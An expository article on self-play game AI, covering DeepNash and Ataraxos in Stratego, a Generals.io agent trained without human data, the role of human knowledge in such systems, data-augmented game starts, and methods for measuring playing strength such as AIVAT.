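Until 2025, the best human Stratego players were stronger than any program. At the start of a game, each player arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows of a 10-by-10 board, hiding their types from the opponent. The movable pieces have ten ranks, from the Spy up to the Marshal. The Bombs and the Flag cannot move. Players take turns moving one piece one square forward, back or sideways, except that Scouts can move any distance in a straight line. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. Both players then see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. The ranking has a few exceptions. For example, a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it, and Bombs defeat every attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent without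 a legal move. In online competition, the game is a draw after 200 moves in a row without an attack.

### DeepNash

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the largest attempt at Stratego before Ataraxos. Its program DeepNash learned from self-play using regularized Nash dynamics and chose moves directly from its network, without search. According to Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, using 1,024 nodes of Google's specialized processors. One of DeepNash's designers told them from memory that the training took two to three months, which would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

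DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had won 84% of its games against top expert players on the games site Gravon, placing it among the site's top three players of all time. It also won more than 97% of its games against the best existing Stratego programs.

In one published example of its bluffing, DeepNash chased an enemy Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The human opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal and tried to ambush it with the Spy, which DeepNash captured. This is the same kind of bluff as betting a jack in Kuhn poker. It works only if the chasing piece is sometimes as strong as it looks.

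Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result is weak evidence of how DeepNash compares with the best humans. The 84% comes from 42 wins in 50 games in April 2022. By then most players had left Gravon, whose final ranking for that year lists only 25 names, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level. They didn't know they were facing a program or taking part in an evaluation, so they may not have tried their hardest, and they had no reason to look for weaknesses in a fixed strategy and exploit them in later games.

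Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they have an interest in this comparison, but DeepNash's record at the 2023 Stratego World Championship supports them. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer, beat it. DeepNash was clearly strong but not superhuman. Sokota and colleagues later asked for a match between DeepNash and Ataraxos, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

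### How Ataraxos learned to set up and move its pieces

*Nature* published the Ataraxos paper in October 2026. Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both learn from the same games, because the setup network supplies the starting positions and the move network determines who wins from them.

The setup network fills the 40 squares one at a time, row by row. At each square, it gives a probability for each type of piece, given the pieces already placed. It also predicts the result of the game from the unfinished setup, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If it predicts an average result of 0.1 after twenty pieces and the game ends in a win, the estimated advantage of the next placement is 0.9, apart from a bonus for keeping setups varied, and training makes that placement more likely. Before each game, the program randomly mirrors the setup from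 left to right or leaves it as is.

The move network takes in the board and what the player knows about each piece's history. It outputs a probability for each legal move and for each possible result of the game. It is trained with a version of PPO that includes the two penalties of magnetic mirror descent. The magnet is a policy that chooses a movable piece at random and then moves it at random.

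The magnet's strength starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds of training. The learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005 over the same period, but on a different schedule. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the magnet too quickly, the policy improved rapidly at first but lost its randomness. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. Weakening the magnet too slowly left the policy underdeveloped.

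In each round, the program plays 202 more moves in each of 24,576 simultaneous games, or about 5 million moves in total, but it trains the move network on at most a quarter of them. It keeps the moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, and drops any with an advantage within 0.01 of zero. In a position that is already won or lost, for example, most moves don't affect the result, so the network can learn little from them. This filter made each round about 2.5 times faster. It also made the network learn more from the same number of games and end up stronger, which Sokota and colleagues say needs further investigation.

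Ataraxos trained with a stricter draw rule than the one it would face in matches, with games ending after 100 moves without a battle instead of 200. This worked better, possibly because it discouraged aimless play.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's processors for 2 to 3 months | 16 Nvidia H100s for a week, plus 4 for 4 days to train the belief network |
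| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

Ataraxos cost a few hundred times less to train than DeepNash, counting only the final training runs and not the experiments that led to them. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed only about one thirtieth as many games and one hundredth as many training examples.

### Guessing the hidden pieces and looking ahead

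After training the setup and move networks, Sokota and colleagues trained a belief network on games those networks had played. It predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one by one, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. Humans often reach positions that would not occur in self-play, so the researchers randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training, a standard way to make a network more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

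Ataraxos plays its setups exactly as the setup network produces them. For each move, though, it searches as follows:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that is 50 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement. After each one, the move network plays another 39 moves for both sides.
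3. It averages the results that the move network predicts from the final positions. This gives each legal move a value q.
4. It updates the policy for this one decision and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

The update is the one from magnetic mirror descent:

π_new(a) ∝ [e^{q(a)} · ρ(a)^{0.002} · π(a)^{0.02}]^{1/0.022}

Here π is the move network's policy and ρ is the magnet. Suppose the network gives move A three times the probability of move B, but the search gives B a value 0.05 higher, equivalent to 2.5 more wins per hundred games. If the magnet gives both moves equal probability, B becomes about 3.6 times as likely as A. The search can therefore reverse the network's ranking of the moves, but the network's probabilities still affect the result.

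Sokota and colleagues measured, in Elo points, how much each part of the search contributes. On this rating scale, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| 10 moves deep, 200 simulated games | 0.26 | 2169 | 2153–2186 |
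| Full search, no magnet | 1.26 | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Full search, beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Full search, not held near the move network's policy | 1.26 | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The full search adds 123 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the move network alone. A much smaller search achieves 60% of that gain in a fifth of the time. Replacing the belief network with the probabilities that would hold if the opponent had set up and moved at random lowers the rating by 70 points, though the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. Elo is only a rough guide in Stratego, because good play involves so much randomness that the gap between two players can look smaller than their results against others would suggest.

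In the last row, the same search with one term removed plays far worse than no search at all. Without that term, the exponent in the formula rises from about 45 to 500. A difference of 0.01 between two estimated values then makes the higher-valued move about 150 times as likely, so the program nearly always plays the move with the highest estimated value. Because both sides follow the move network in the simulated games, some moves get high values only because they exploit that network's habits, and they fail against other opponents.

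Sokota and colleagues also tested training without the filter, without the falling learning rate, and without the weakening magnet, using three random seeds for each. Each removal clearly affected performance. In a single run with random setups, the program hardly improved. Random setups are weak, and they gave the move network wrong assumptions about where its opponents keep their pieces. The researchers did not readjust the other settings in any of these tests, so the results show how much each part matters in this design, not how well another design could do without it.

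### Niemeijer, the championship and Barrage

The series against Niemeijer took place over three weeks on Strategus, the main site for online competition. Each player had 15 minutes per game plus three seconds per move. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He could prepare between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could reuse anything that worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's online archive of the games, also notes this.

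Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. Strong Stratego players take risks and randomize, so even a clearly better player loses some games. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says margins at the top are very thin. Most of the objections to DeepNash's Gravon result do not apply here, because Niemeijer knew what he was playing against, had a reason to look for weaknesses, and had 20 games to find them.

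At the 2025 World Championship in August, Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games against attendees and won 38. DeepNash had won 19 of 28 at the same event two years earlier. The opponents weren't the same, but the difference is large.

Barrage Stratego is a faster version with eight pieces per player. It involves more risk and bluffing, and luck affects individual games more. The belief network for Barrage was still training when the tests began, so the first three series used the move network without search.

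| Opponent | World ranking | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | no search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | no search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | no search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first result against Niemeijer is close enough that it could be luck. He then played the version with search. It chose its setups in the same way, so he already had 50 games of experience with them, but it beat him by a wider margin than the version without search had.

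### How Ataraxos plays, according to its opponents

Players who watched or faced Ataraxos described a style unlike that of top humans. What follows is their impressions, which nobody has measured.

They found its setups less predictable than human ones and more aggressive, with valuable pieces near the front. It also placed its Flag in a back corner more often than humans do, although humans consider that position hard to defend. (One feature of the setups has been counted. About two thirds of the time, Bombs enclose the Flag.)

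During the game, they found it hard to tell what a piece was from how it moved. Self-play should produce this effect. The program trains against a copy of itself, and if its strong pieces moved differently from its weak ones, the copy could learn to recognize them. Training would then favor movements that reveal less.

Players also reported that Ataraxos keeps its Scouts until much later in the game than humans do. It rarely uses some bluffs common among humans, but uses others that humans consider far too risky. To the players, its gambles seemed arrogant, as if it didn't respect the opponent, and it seemed uncannily lucky, always having the right pieces in the right places.

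When Ataraxos is behind, it stalls and harasses the opponent's pieces to slow the game down, which some players consider rude. One reason is that it learned from game results, in which a draw is worth more than a loss and rudeness isn't penalized. For similar reasons, it accepts a draw in the opening more readily than humans do if it would probably lose points by continuing, as it did in the eleventh game against Niemeijer.

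### Generals.io without intermediate rewards

In Generals.io, both players move at the same time, every half second, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Armies fight by subtraction, so 30 units attacking 20 leave 10. Each general produces a unit every second turn, and each cell a player owns gains one every 50 turns. A scoreboard shows both players how much land and how many units each side has.

Straka and colleagues trained their agent only on the final result, although its self-play games averaged about 730 turns. A single network, similar in size to Ataraxos's move network, played both sides. They used PPO with an entropy bonus and a filter, borrowed from Ataraxos, that keeps the quarter of moves with the largest advantages. Training took a week on four Nvidia H200 processors.

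In early training the generals were only 2 to 6 steps apart, so that even random play could find them. The distance increased in four stages to between 17 and 28 steps, and in the real game it is at least 17. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. This is a low standard, so the easier stages taught it little more than how to find and capture a general.

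Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents to find out whether intermediate rewards would have helped. Four were rewarded only for the final result. The other four also gained reward when their share of armies or land grew, and lost it when the share shrank. For example, a player with 60% more units than the opponent held an extra 0.3 points. These gains and losses cancel out by the end of the game, so in theory the best policy stays the same.

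The extra rewards sped up learning. Agents with them led by an average of about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48 hours, when the agents in two of the four pairs were level. Straka and colleagues suspect that the gap would shrink further with longer training. They have not tested this, but their main agent, which trained without such rewards on about ten times as much data, became the strongest player of the game. Training on wins and losses therefore doesn't seem to inevitably produce the overly aggressive style of the earlier Generals.io agent.

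### How one result can teach early moves

The result of a 730-turn game is weak evidence about any single move. Suppose an opening move raises a player's average result by 0.02, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Detecting this from final results alone would take about 5,000 games with the move and 5,000 without it just to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.02, the size of the improvement.

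The programs get around this by learning to predict the result from each position and using changes in the prediction to judge moves. The predictions are easiest to learn near the end of a game, when one side is about to capture the general or the Flag. Ataraxos's move network learns to make its predictions match a blend of its own later predictions and, if the game has finished, the actual result. Once the network can recognize winning positions, it learns that the positions shortly before them are good too, and so on back to the opening. It also applies what it has learned to similar positions, so it doesn't have to see each one many times.

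A neutral castle in Generals.io starts with 40 to 50 units, and a player must lose the same number to capture it. The castle then produces one unit every second turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to make up the loss. Until then the player is weaker and easier to attack, so a program that judged the capture by the next few turns would avoid it.

The agent's advantage estimates mostly depend on the next few turns. Straka and colleagues set λ to 0.9 in generalized advantage estimation, so a surprise k turns after a move has a weight of 0.9^k. The weight falls below 0.1 after 22 turns, to about 0.0002 after 80, and to around 10^−34 after 730, so the result of a game that long contributes practically nothing directly to the estimate for its first move.

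The castle's long-term value has to come from the network's predictions of the game's result. If players with an extra castle and a smaller army usually won from a certain kind of position, the network learns to predict a good result there. The prediction then rises as soon as a player captures the castle, so the moves that led to the capture get credit immediately. If the predictions are wrong, the credit is also wrong until enough results have corrected them.

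Many reinforcement learning programs also discount later rewards, which would be a problem in such long games. With a discount of 1% per turn, a win after 730 turns would be worth only 0.0007 times as much as an immediate win. Straka and colleagues used no discount, so a late win counted as much as an early one.

The reliance on predictions is even clearer in Ataraxos. It trained on 208 billion moves from 163 million games, an average of nearly 1,300 moves per game, but each round of training covers only 202. Most moves are therefore used for training before anyone has won the game, and the network has to evaluate them entirely by its own predictions.

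The setup network is an exception because it learns directly from the final result, even though it makes its decisions before the first move. Sokota and colleagues found that this worked better for setups than learning from intermediate predictions, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. The final result is a very noisy signal for 40 placements made more than a thousand moves earlier. But every game supplies two setups, so the noise had averaged out over more than 300 million setups by the end of training.

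### Two tricks from Ataraxos, tested again

Straka and colleagues tested the filter and another technique that both teams used. For the filter, they compared keeping 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the moves, using 20 runs of 24 hours each. The filtered settings ended 150 to 250 Elo points higher on average than the unfiltered one. All the settings learned about equally fast for the same number of games played, so the benefit came from shorter rounds, which took about 9 seconds with the strictest filter and 20 without one. In Ataraxos, filtering also improved what the network learned from each game, but this second benefit may not carry over to other games.

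Both teams also played their matches with an average of the network's parameters over recent training instead of the latest version. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their policies, but here the averaged versions are similar and come from the same run. In Generals.io, the average was weaker than the latest version during the first few thousand rounds, while it still included many poor early parameters. From round 4,000 it was ahead at every test, by 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average preserves ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer meets in self-play.

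The researchers were less convinced that the exact schedule matters. They tried three combinations of schedules for the learning rate and the entropy bonus, each only once, and got similar results. They suspect that the range over which these values decrease matters more than the shape of the curve.

### Results on the public ladder

Straka and colleagues entered a fixed version of the agent in the public one-on-one rankings of Generals.io from April 8 to June 8, 2026. It finished first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against humans in the highest rating group, it won 69.6% of its rated games.

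Two players shared the highest human rating in that period. Counting some games played later, the agent won 189 games to 67 against one of them, Mithraaaa, whom players generally consider the best ever. It beat the other, shimatetsu, less decisively, by 32 to 18. Mithraaaa had far more opportunity than Niemeijer to find a weakness, because he played 256 games against an agent that never changed, but he still lost nearly three quarters of them.

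The agent also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe. It won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, the earlier agent that had learned from human games and shaped rewards, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

The Generals.io agent ran on a laptop without a graphics processor, taking about 32 milliseconds to choose each action. Humans have only half a second per turn, so some of the agent's advantage may come from speed rather than better strategy. This is less of a concern in Stratego, where Niemeijer had minutes to think about a difficult position.

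### Following a general nobody can see

Unlike Ataraxos, the Generals.io agent has no separate belief network and doesn't search, but it must still work out where the enemy general might be. Straka and colleagues found signs of this when they examined the 56 attention heads in its network, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next stage of the calculation. Most had no clear meaning, but one seemed to track the hidden general.

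In one game, this head first gave most weight to a broad band of the map away from the agent's own general, which fits the rule that the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. After the first contact with the enemy, it narrowed to about a third of the map. Eleven turns later, it focused more on one candidate area, although the agent had seen nothing new. This may be because an enemy starting closer would already have attacked.

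Straka and colleagues then checked the head against the general's true location in 2,048 games, dividing the map into 64 blocks of three by three cells. Before contact, the block with the most weight was the right one only 3% of the time. Between contact and the discovery of the general, it was right 32% of the time and within one block 79% of the time. A random guess would be right 1.6% of the time and within one block 12% of the time. A guesser who knew the rule about starting distances could do better than that, but the rule doesn't account for a success rate twenty times higher.

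These results show that the network contains information about the general's likely position. Straka and colleagues did not test how altering this head affects the agent's play, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the head to choose its moves.

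## What human knowledge is left in each system

DeepNash, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues all learned without human games. But people chose each network's inputs and how its training begins, and for DeepNash they also wrote rules that override some of its moves. Only some of these choices contain ideas about good play. The difference is easiest to see by starting with a program whose strategy is entirely hand-written.

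### Human.exe, a strategy written by hand

According to Straka and colleagues, Human.exe, the Generals.io program that does no learning, goes through about thirty plans in a fixed order every turn and plays the first one that applies. Its planners use standard algorithms:

- *Gathering an army.* A player's units lie on many different cells, and collecting them takes time. Human.exe treats this as a prize-collecting Steiner tree problem, which means finding a connected set of cells whose units are worth the cost of connecting them.
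- *Expanding.* It groups neighboring cells into regions and uses a min-cost flow algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to move quantities through a network, to send units toward new land.
- *Using limited turns.* It treats possible routes as items in a knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and takes up limited space. Suppose ten turns remain before the next land bonus. One route captures six cells in seven turns, and two others capture four cells in five turns each. The two shorter routes together are the better choice.
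- *Fighting.* It looks for narrow passages where it can intercept an approaching army.

Human.exe also has a hand-made belief model. When an enemy army disappears into the fog, the program tracks it along several possible routes. It uses changes in the scoreboard and the places where armies reappear to estimate where the enemy general is and how much land and how many units are hidden. The game's rules make some of these inferences quite exact. For example, if the enemy's total grows by two units every second turn, with no fighting and no land bonus, the enemy must own one castle, because the general alone produces only one unit in that time.

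In a program like this, people decide which plans exist, which come first and what the hidden information probably is. If two plans are in the wrong order, a developer has to notice and swap them. Such a program can still play very well. Zero v3, the earlier agent that learned from human games and shaped rewards, won only 54.8% of its 529 games against Human.exe.

### AlphaStar's replays and OpenAI Five's rewards

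AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs for real-time strategy games, combined self-play with different kinds of human help. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which players build bases and armies on a map they can only partly see. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map.

AlphaStar learned its starting policy from human games, by imitating the actions players chose in each situation, and then trained further with reinforcement learning. Self-play therefore began with a competent player, but the first opponents and strategies it encountered came from human play.

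It then trained in a league of agents. The main agents were meant to become strong players, and the others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DeepNash, compares this league to policy-space response oracles, the method that grows a population of opponents.

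OpenAI Five used no human games, but it did use reward shaping, which gave it frequent rewards during each game. To write such rewards, the designers need to know which intermediate achievements are worth having. If they reward one too highly, the program may pursue it even when that makes winning less likely.

OpenAI Five also played some of its training games against earlier versions of itself, and the mix of these opponents changed during training. Unlike the rewards, this method uses no human knowledge of Dota. It addresses the cycling that occurs in rock-paper-scissors and would work in any other game. The same is true of AlphaStar's league, except that its agents started from human play.

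Perolat and colleagues call past opponents, shaped rewards and expert data "helpful tricks", but say these methods lack theoretical foundations, are hard to tune and do not transfer easily to new games. They designed DeepNash to use none of the three.

### Eight programs compared

The table shows where human knowledge could have entered each program. A dash leaves the question open and does not mean "none".

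| Program | Human games | Reward shaping | Hand-chosen input features | Abstraction | Training curriculum | Rules added at play time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human.exe | No training | No training | Hand-made belief model | Cells grouped into regions | No training | The whole strategy: about thirty ranked plans |
| Libratus | None | None | No network | Similar hands and bets merged in the blueprint | None | None, but it solves subgames |
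| DeepStack | None | None | Probabilities of both players' hands, public cards, pot size | A few bet sizes | Randomly generated poker situations | None, but it solves every situation again |
| AlphaStar | Imitated before self-play | – | – | – | League with exploiters | – |
| OpenAI Five | None | Dense, designed by people | – | – | Pool of past opponents | – |
| DeepNash | None | None | 82 layers, including deductions from the rules and the last 40 moves | None | None | Several, including rules about Stratego tactics |
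| Ataraxos | None | None | 487 layers, including threats, evasions and protection | None | Stricter draw rule | None, but it searches |
| Generals.io agent | None | None | 38 layers, including memory of what it has seen, plus two scoreboard histories | None | Generals start close together | None |

A layer here is a grid of numbers the size of the board. For example, one of DeepNash's layers marks the lakes, which no piece can enter.

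### Advice and engineering

Strategic advice covers which actions or positions are good, or how a sensible opponent behaves. Engineering choices determine how the program receives information, expresses its moves, and uses its computing time. A good way to tell them apart is to ask whether the choice could be wrong against an opponent with an unusual style.

Most of DeepNash's inputs pass this test. For each enemy piece, the network receives the probability of every type, calculated as if every arrangement the moves so far allow were equally likely. At the start, each enemy piece has a 1 in 40 chance of being the Marshal and a 6 in 40 chance of being a Bomb. Once a piece moves, it can't be a Bomb or the Flag, so its chance of being the Marshal rises to 1 in 33. If it moves more than one square in one turn, it must be a Scout. Perolat and colleagues call such deductions "policy independent"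 because they hold no matter how the opponent plays.

The split between setup and movement in Ataraxos is also an engineering choice. The game already has these two phases, and Sokota and colleagues gave each its own network because the tasks have little in common and the networks learned best with different designs and settings. DeepNash handles both phases with one network that has separate outputs for each. It places the Flag first, then the Bombs, then the Marshal and the other pieces in a fixed order, while Ataraxos fills the board square by square. Both methods can produce every legal setup, so neither builds in human judgment about which setups are good.

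The Generals.io agent's memory is a similar case. Its network sees only the current position, so Straka and colleagues added layers that record any general, castle or mountain it has seen before. Generals don't move, so a remembered location is always correct. Enemy armies move, so the agent receives the number of units it last saw on each cell and how long ago it saw them. It also receives the current point in the 50-turn production cycle. The designers chose these features because they knew what matters in the game, but the agent had to learn how to use them.

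Ataraxos's inputs contain more human knowledge than this. They record whether each piece has ever threatened an enemy piece, evaded a threat or protected another piece, and which types of known pieces were involved. They also distinguish six ways of losing a piece, such as attacking an unknown piece or being attacked while still hidden. These inputs are all factual, but people selected them from a very long history because Stratego players find them informative.

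Sokota and colleagues chose by hand what the network should remember, instead of having it learn this. They found that designs that process the history directly gave much stronger results for the same computation in the belief network, but not in learning which moves to make, where the extra time and memory outweighed the benefit. The hand-chosen features therefore serve partly to save computation, and Sokota and colleagues think they could become less useful if more computation were available.

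Abstraction restricts a program more than any of these input features. A network can learn to ignore a feature, but when designers merge two poker hands into one bucket, the blueprint strategy has to play them the same way. Libratus could correct some of the resulting errors by searching during play.

### The rules DeepNash used against people

DeepNash was trained from the rules alone, but Perolat and colleagues list several adjustments they made to the trained network's play in the version that played on Gravon.

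The first contains no knowledge of Stratego. DeepNash drops moves with a probability below 3% and rounds the remaining probabilities to sixteenths. This removes blunders that keep a small probability after training, as sharpening does for VRPO's poker policy. In a game as long as Stratego, an opponent could make harmless moves until one of these blunders occurred.

Two other adjustments changed how DeepNash behaved toward people. It tended to threaten a weaker piece repeatedly by moving back and forth, which annoyed human opponents and sometimes led to a draw in a game it could have won. One rule limited these repeated threats. Another changed the network's input to show a draw as closer than it was. After 100 moves without an attack, halfway to the draw limit, the network received the input for 150.

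The fourth adjustment, the memory heuristic, is plainly strategic advice. It assumes that a Spy would attack a known Marshal, that a Marshal would attack a known General or Colonel if no enemy piece could recapture, and that a General would attack a known Colonel under the same condition. If a player passes up such an attack with a piece, DeepNash rules out the type that would have made it for that piece.

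Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions sometimes fail, even in self-play. An opponent who knew about them could decline to capture a Colonel with the Marshal, and DeepNash would then wrongly rule out the Marshal for that piece. Declining a capture can also be good play. In one game, DeepNash assigned zero probability to capturing a Captain with its General, probably because keeping the General hidden was worth more than the Captain.

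Ataraxos has the same kind of information in a different form. Its inputs record that a piece stood next to a known Marshal and did not attack, but do not rule out that the piece is the Spy. The network learns what the missed attack means from its games rather than from a person, though an unusual opponent could still mislead it.

The last adjustment removes obvious mistakes. DeepNash looks two moves ahead and estimates each move's value, assuming the most favorable hidden pieces. It discards a move if even this optimistic estimate is more than 0.05 below the value of the current position. DeepNash is usually described as playing without search, and this step is a small exception.

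These last two rules probably don't explain DeepNash's strength. The check for mistakes affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns on Gravon, and neither rule significantly improved its results against a copy without them. They seemed to help only against people. From June 2021, Vincent de Boer also looked for weaknesses in successive versions of DeepNash, and his findings guided later improvements. Human expertise therefore influenced the design, even though the training data included no human games.

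### Starting from recorded positions

A program can also use recorded games only for their positions, ignoring the moves. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DAGS, which starts a fraction β of training games from randomly chosen recorded positions. The program plays both sides from there. The simulator restores the complete position, including what is hidden, but each player still sees only what the rules allow.

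Starting the program from recorded positions is meant for games with few strategic choices but long sequences of skilled actions between them, such as shooters and real-time strategy games. A program that hasn't yet learned to cross the map can't find out whether attacking was a good idea. A recorded position can start it close to the attack.

Lanier and colleagues needed games that were hard to explore but small enough to calculate exploitability. They took Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, and turned every decision into a walk across a grid. To bet in Kuhn poker, for example, a player must reach the betting square. The squares are 10 or 20 steps away, and the player has exactly that many steps. A player who fails to arrive forfeits the game, which is worse than any normal loss.

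A player who moves at random almost never reaches a distant square. Each step has five options (four directions and standing still), which gives 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences. At most 252 of them, or about 1 in 39,000, lead to a given square ten steps away. For a square 20 steps away, the chance of arriving in 20 steps is at most 1 in 500 million. For a square three steps away, the chance of arriving in three steps is at least 1 in 125.

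Training ran for 16 million steps in each game, using two versions of PPO with settings tuned for each value of β. When no walking was required, DAGS made little difference. In Goofspiel with ten-step walks, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while DAGS reached much lower values. With 20 steps, ordinary self-play stayed at about 6 and learned practically nothing, but DAGS kept improving. Results in Kuhn poker were similar.

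In a game of hidden information, though, changing the starting positions can change the equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of A and B that illustrated regularized Nash dynamics, with the players' roles swapped. The second player now wins 1 point if both pick A and 10 if both pick B, and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both players still mostly pick A.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. When training starts from their positions just before the second player's choice, the first player has already picked B in half of them. Picking B then earns the second player 4.5 points on average, and picking A earns nothing, so the second player learns to pick B. But a real opponent who expects this will always pick A and win a point every game. In the experiment, training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7, even without walking.

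The remedy is to tell the players whether a game began normally or from a recorded position. They can then learn a separate policy for each kind of start and use only the one for normal starts in matches. Lanier and colleagues proved that if the players reach an equilibrium of the combined game, which includes both kinds of start, their policies for normal starts are an equilibrium of the original game. The two policies share a network, so walking skills learned from recorded positions carry over to normal games. When half the games began each way, this method largely removed the bias and still helped exploration.

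These results show that the method can work, but not how well it would work with records of human play. The "recorded" games came from a script that chose its strategic actions at random and then moved straight to the right square. The script played each game 1,000 times, which covered the few available strategies well, whereas human players may never try some strategies. The experiments also did not compare DAGS with imitation, which Lanier and colleagues admit might work well in such simple grids.

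### When human data helps

Records of human games save the most computation when a random player almost never reaches the important positions. Training for the Generals.io agent could solve this problem by starting with the generals close together. Many games have no such easy version, and in those games, imitating human play or starting from recorded positions may be the way to begin training that takes the least computation.

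Straka and colleagues point out that Generals.io takes so little computing to simulate that an agent can be trained on a single graphics processor, unlike StarCraft II and Dota 2. Their agent's success without human help is therefore weak evidence that, with a reasonable amount of computing, AlphaStar could have succeeded without replays or OpenAI Five without designed rewards.

Ataraxos's play is the clearest sign that human data could limit a program. Its Flag positions and some of its bluffs go against expert opinion, yet it beat the best human player. Training that kept it close to human games would have discouraged these choices. This is an inference, because nobody has trained a version of Ataraxos on human games for comparison. The Generals.io agent's success against zero v3 doesn't settle whether human data is limiting either, since the two agents also differ in their networks and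 amount of training.

In the one small direct test of hand-written advice, Straka and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a pull toward several simple hand-designed policies. They saw no improvement and kept the entropy bonus.

How long the human influence lasts probably matters more than whether there is any. A program that only starts by imitating people can move away from their habits later, although self-play may never find a strategy very different from its starting point. A permanent reward for human-like play or a fixed rule about what opponents do keeps its influence however long training lasts. Recorded positions are less restrictive than either, because they affect where practice begins and leave the program to find its own moves. (Diplomacy, where a program has to cooperate with people, gives human data a different role.)

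## Measuring strength and finding weaknesses

Three measures of a program's strength are whether it beats the best people, how much a perfect adversary could win from it (its exploitability), and how much it wins from weak players. The results can differ widely for the same program.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy has zero exploitability but only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent every round but loses every round to anyone who switches to scissors.

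An equilibrium policy gains only when the opponent takes an action that does badly against it, such as folding a king in Kuhn poker. An opponent who chooses sound actions in the wrong proportions loses nothing against it. In rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against the equilibrium policy, so no opponent can make a mistake. Larger games give opponents many more chances to make mistakes. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) report in *AIVAT* that an equilibrium policy for Leduc poker wins 0.69 chips per hand from a player who calls or raises at random. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs. Sokota and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because scores so close to 100% can't distinguish one strong program from another.

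### Taking the luck out of poker results

Matches against strong human players are expensive, and in poker their results are very noisy. Libratus's match took four professionals 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). In 2015, an earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands it was barely statistically significant.

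In a test of no-limit hold'em by Burch and colleagues, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If Claudico's hands were about as noisy, the standard error after 80,000 hands was 13/√80,000, or 0.046 big blinds per hand. Claudico's loss of 0.09 big blinds per hand is only about two standard errors from zero.

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", to reduce this noise. It combines three adjustments:

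1. *Luck in the deal.* AIVAT estimates the value of the game before and after each chance event and subtracts the difference from the result.
2. *Luck in the program's own choices.* A program that bluffs at random sometimes happens to bluff at a good moment. Its exact probabilities are known, so AIVAT can treat its choices like the deal of a card.
3. *Other hands the program could have held.* The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted in the same way whatever they were. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all those hands, weighted by how likely the program was to play each one this way.

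Kuhn poker illustrates the first adjustment. In the equilibrium with α = 1/3, the first player wins an average of 7/6 chips with the king, loses 1/3 with the queen, and loses 1 with the jack. The average over all three cards is −1/18, so being dealt the king is worth 7/6 + 1/18 = 1.22 chips of luck. If the first player wins one chip with the king, the adjusted result is −0.22, slightly worse than their overall average of −0.06.

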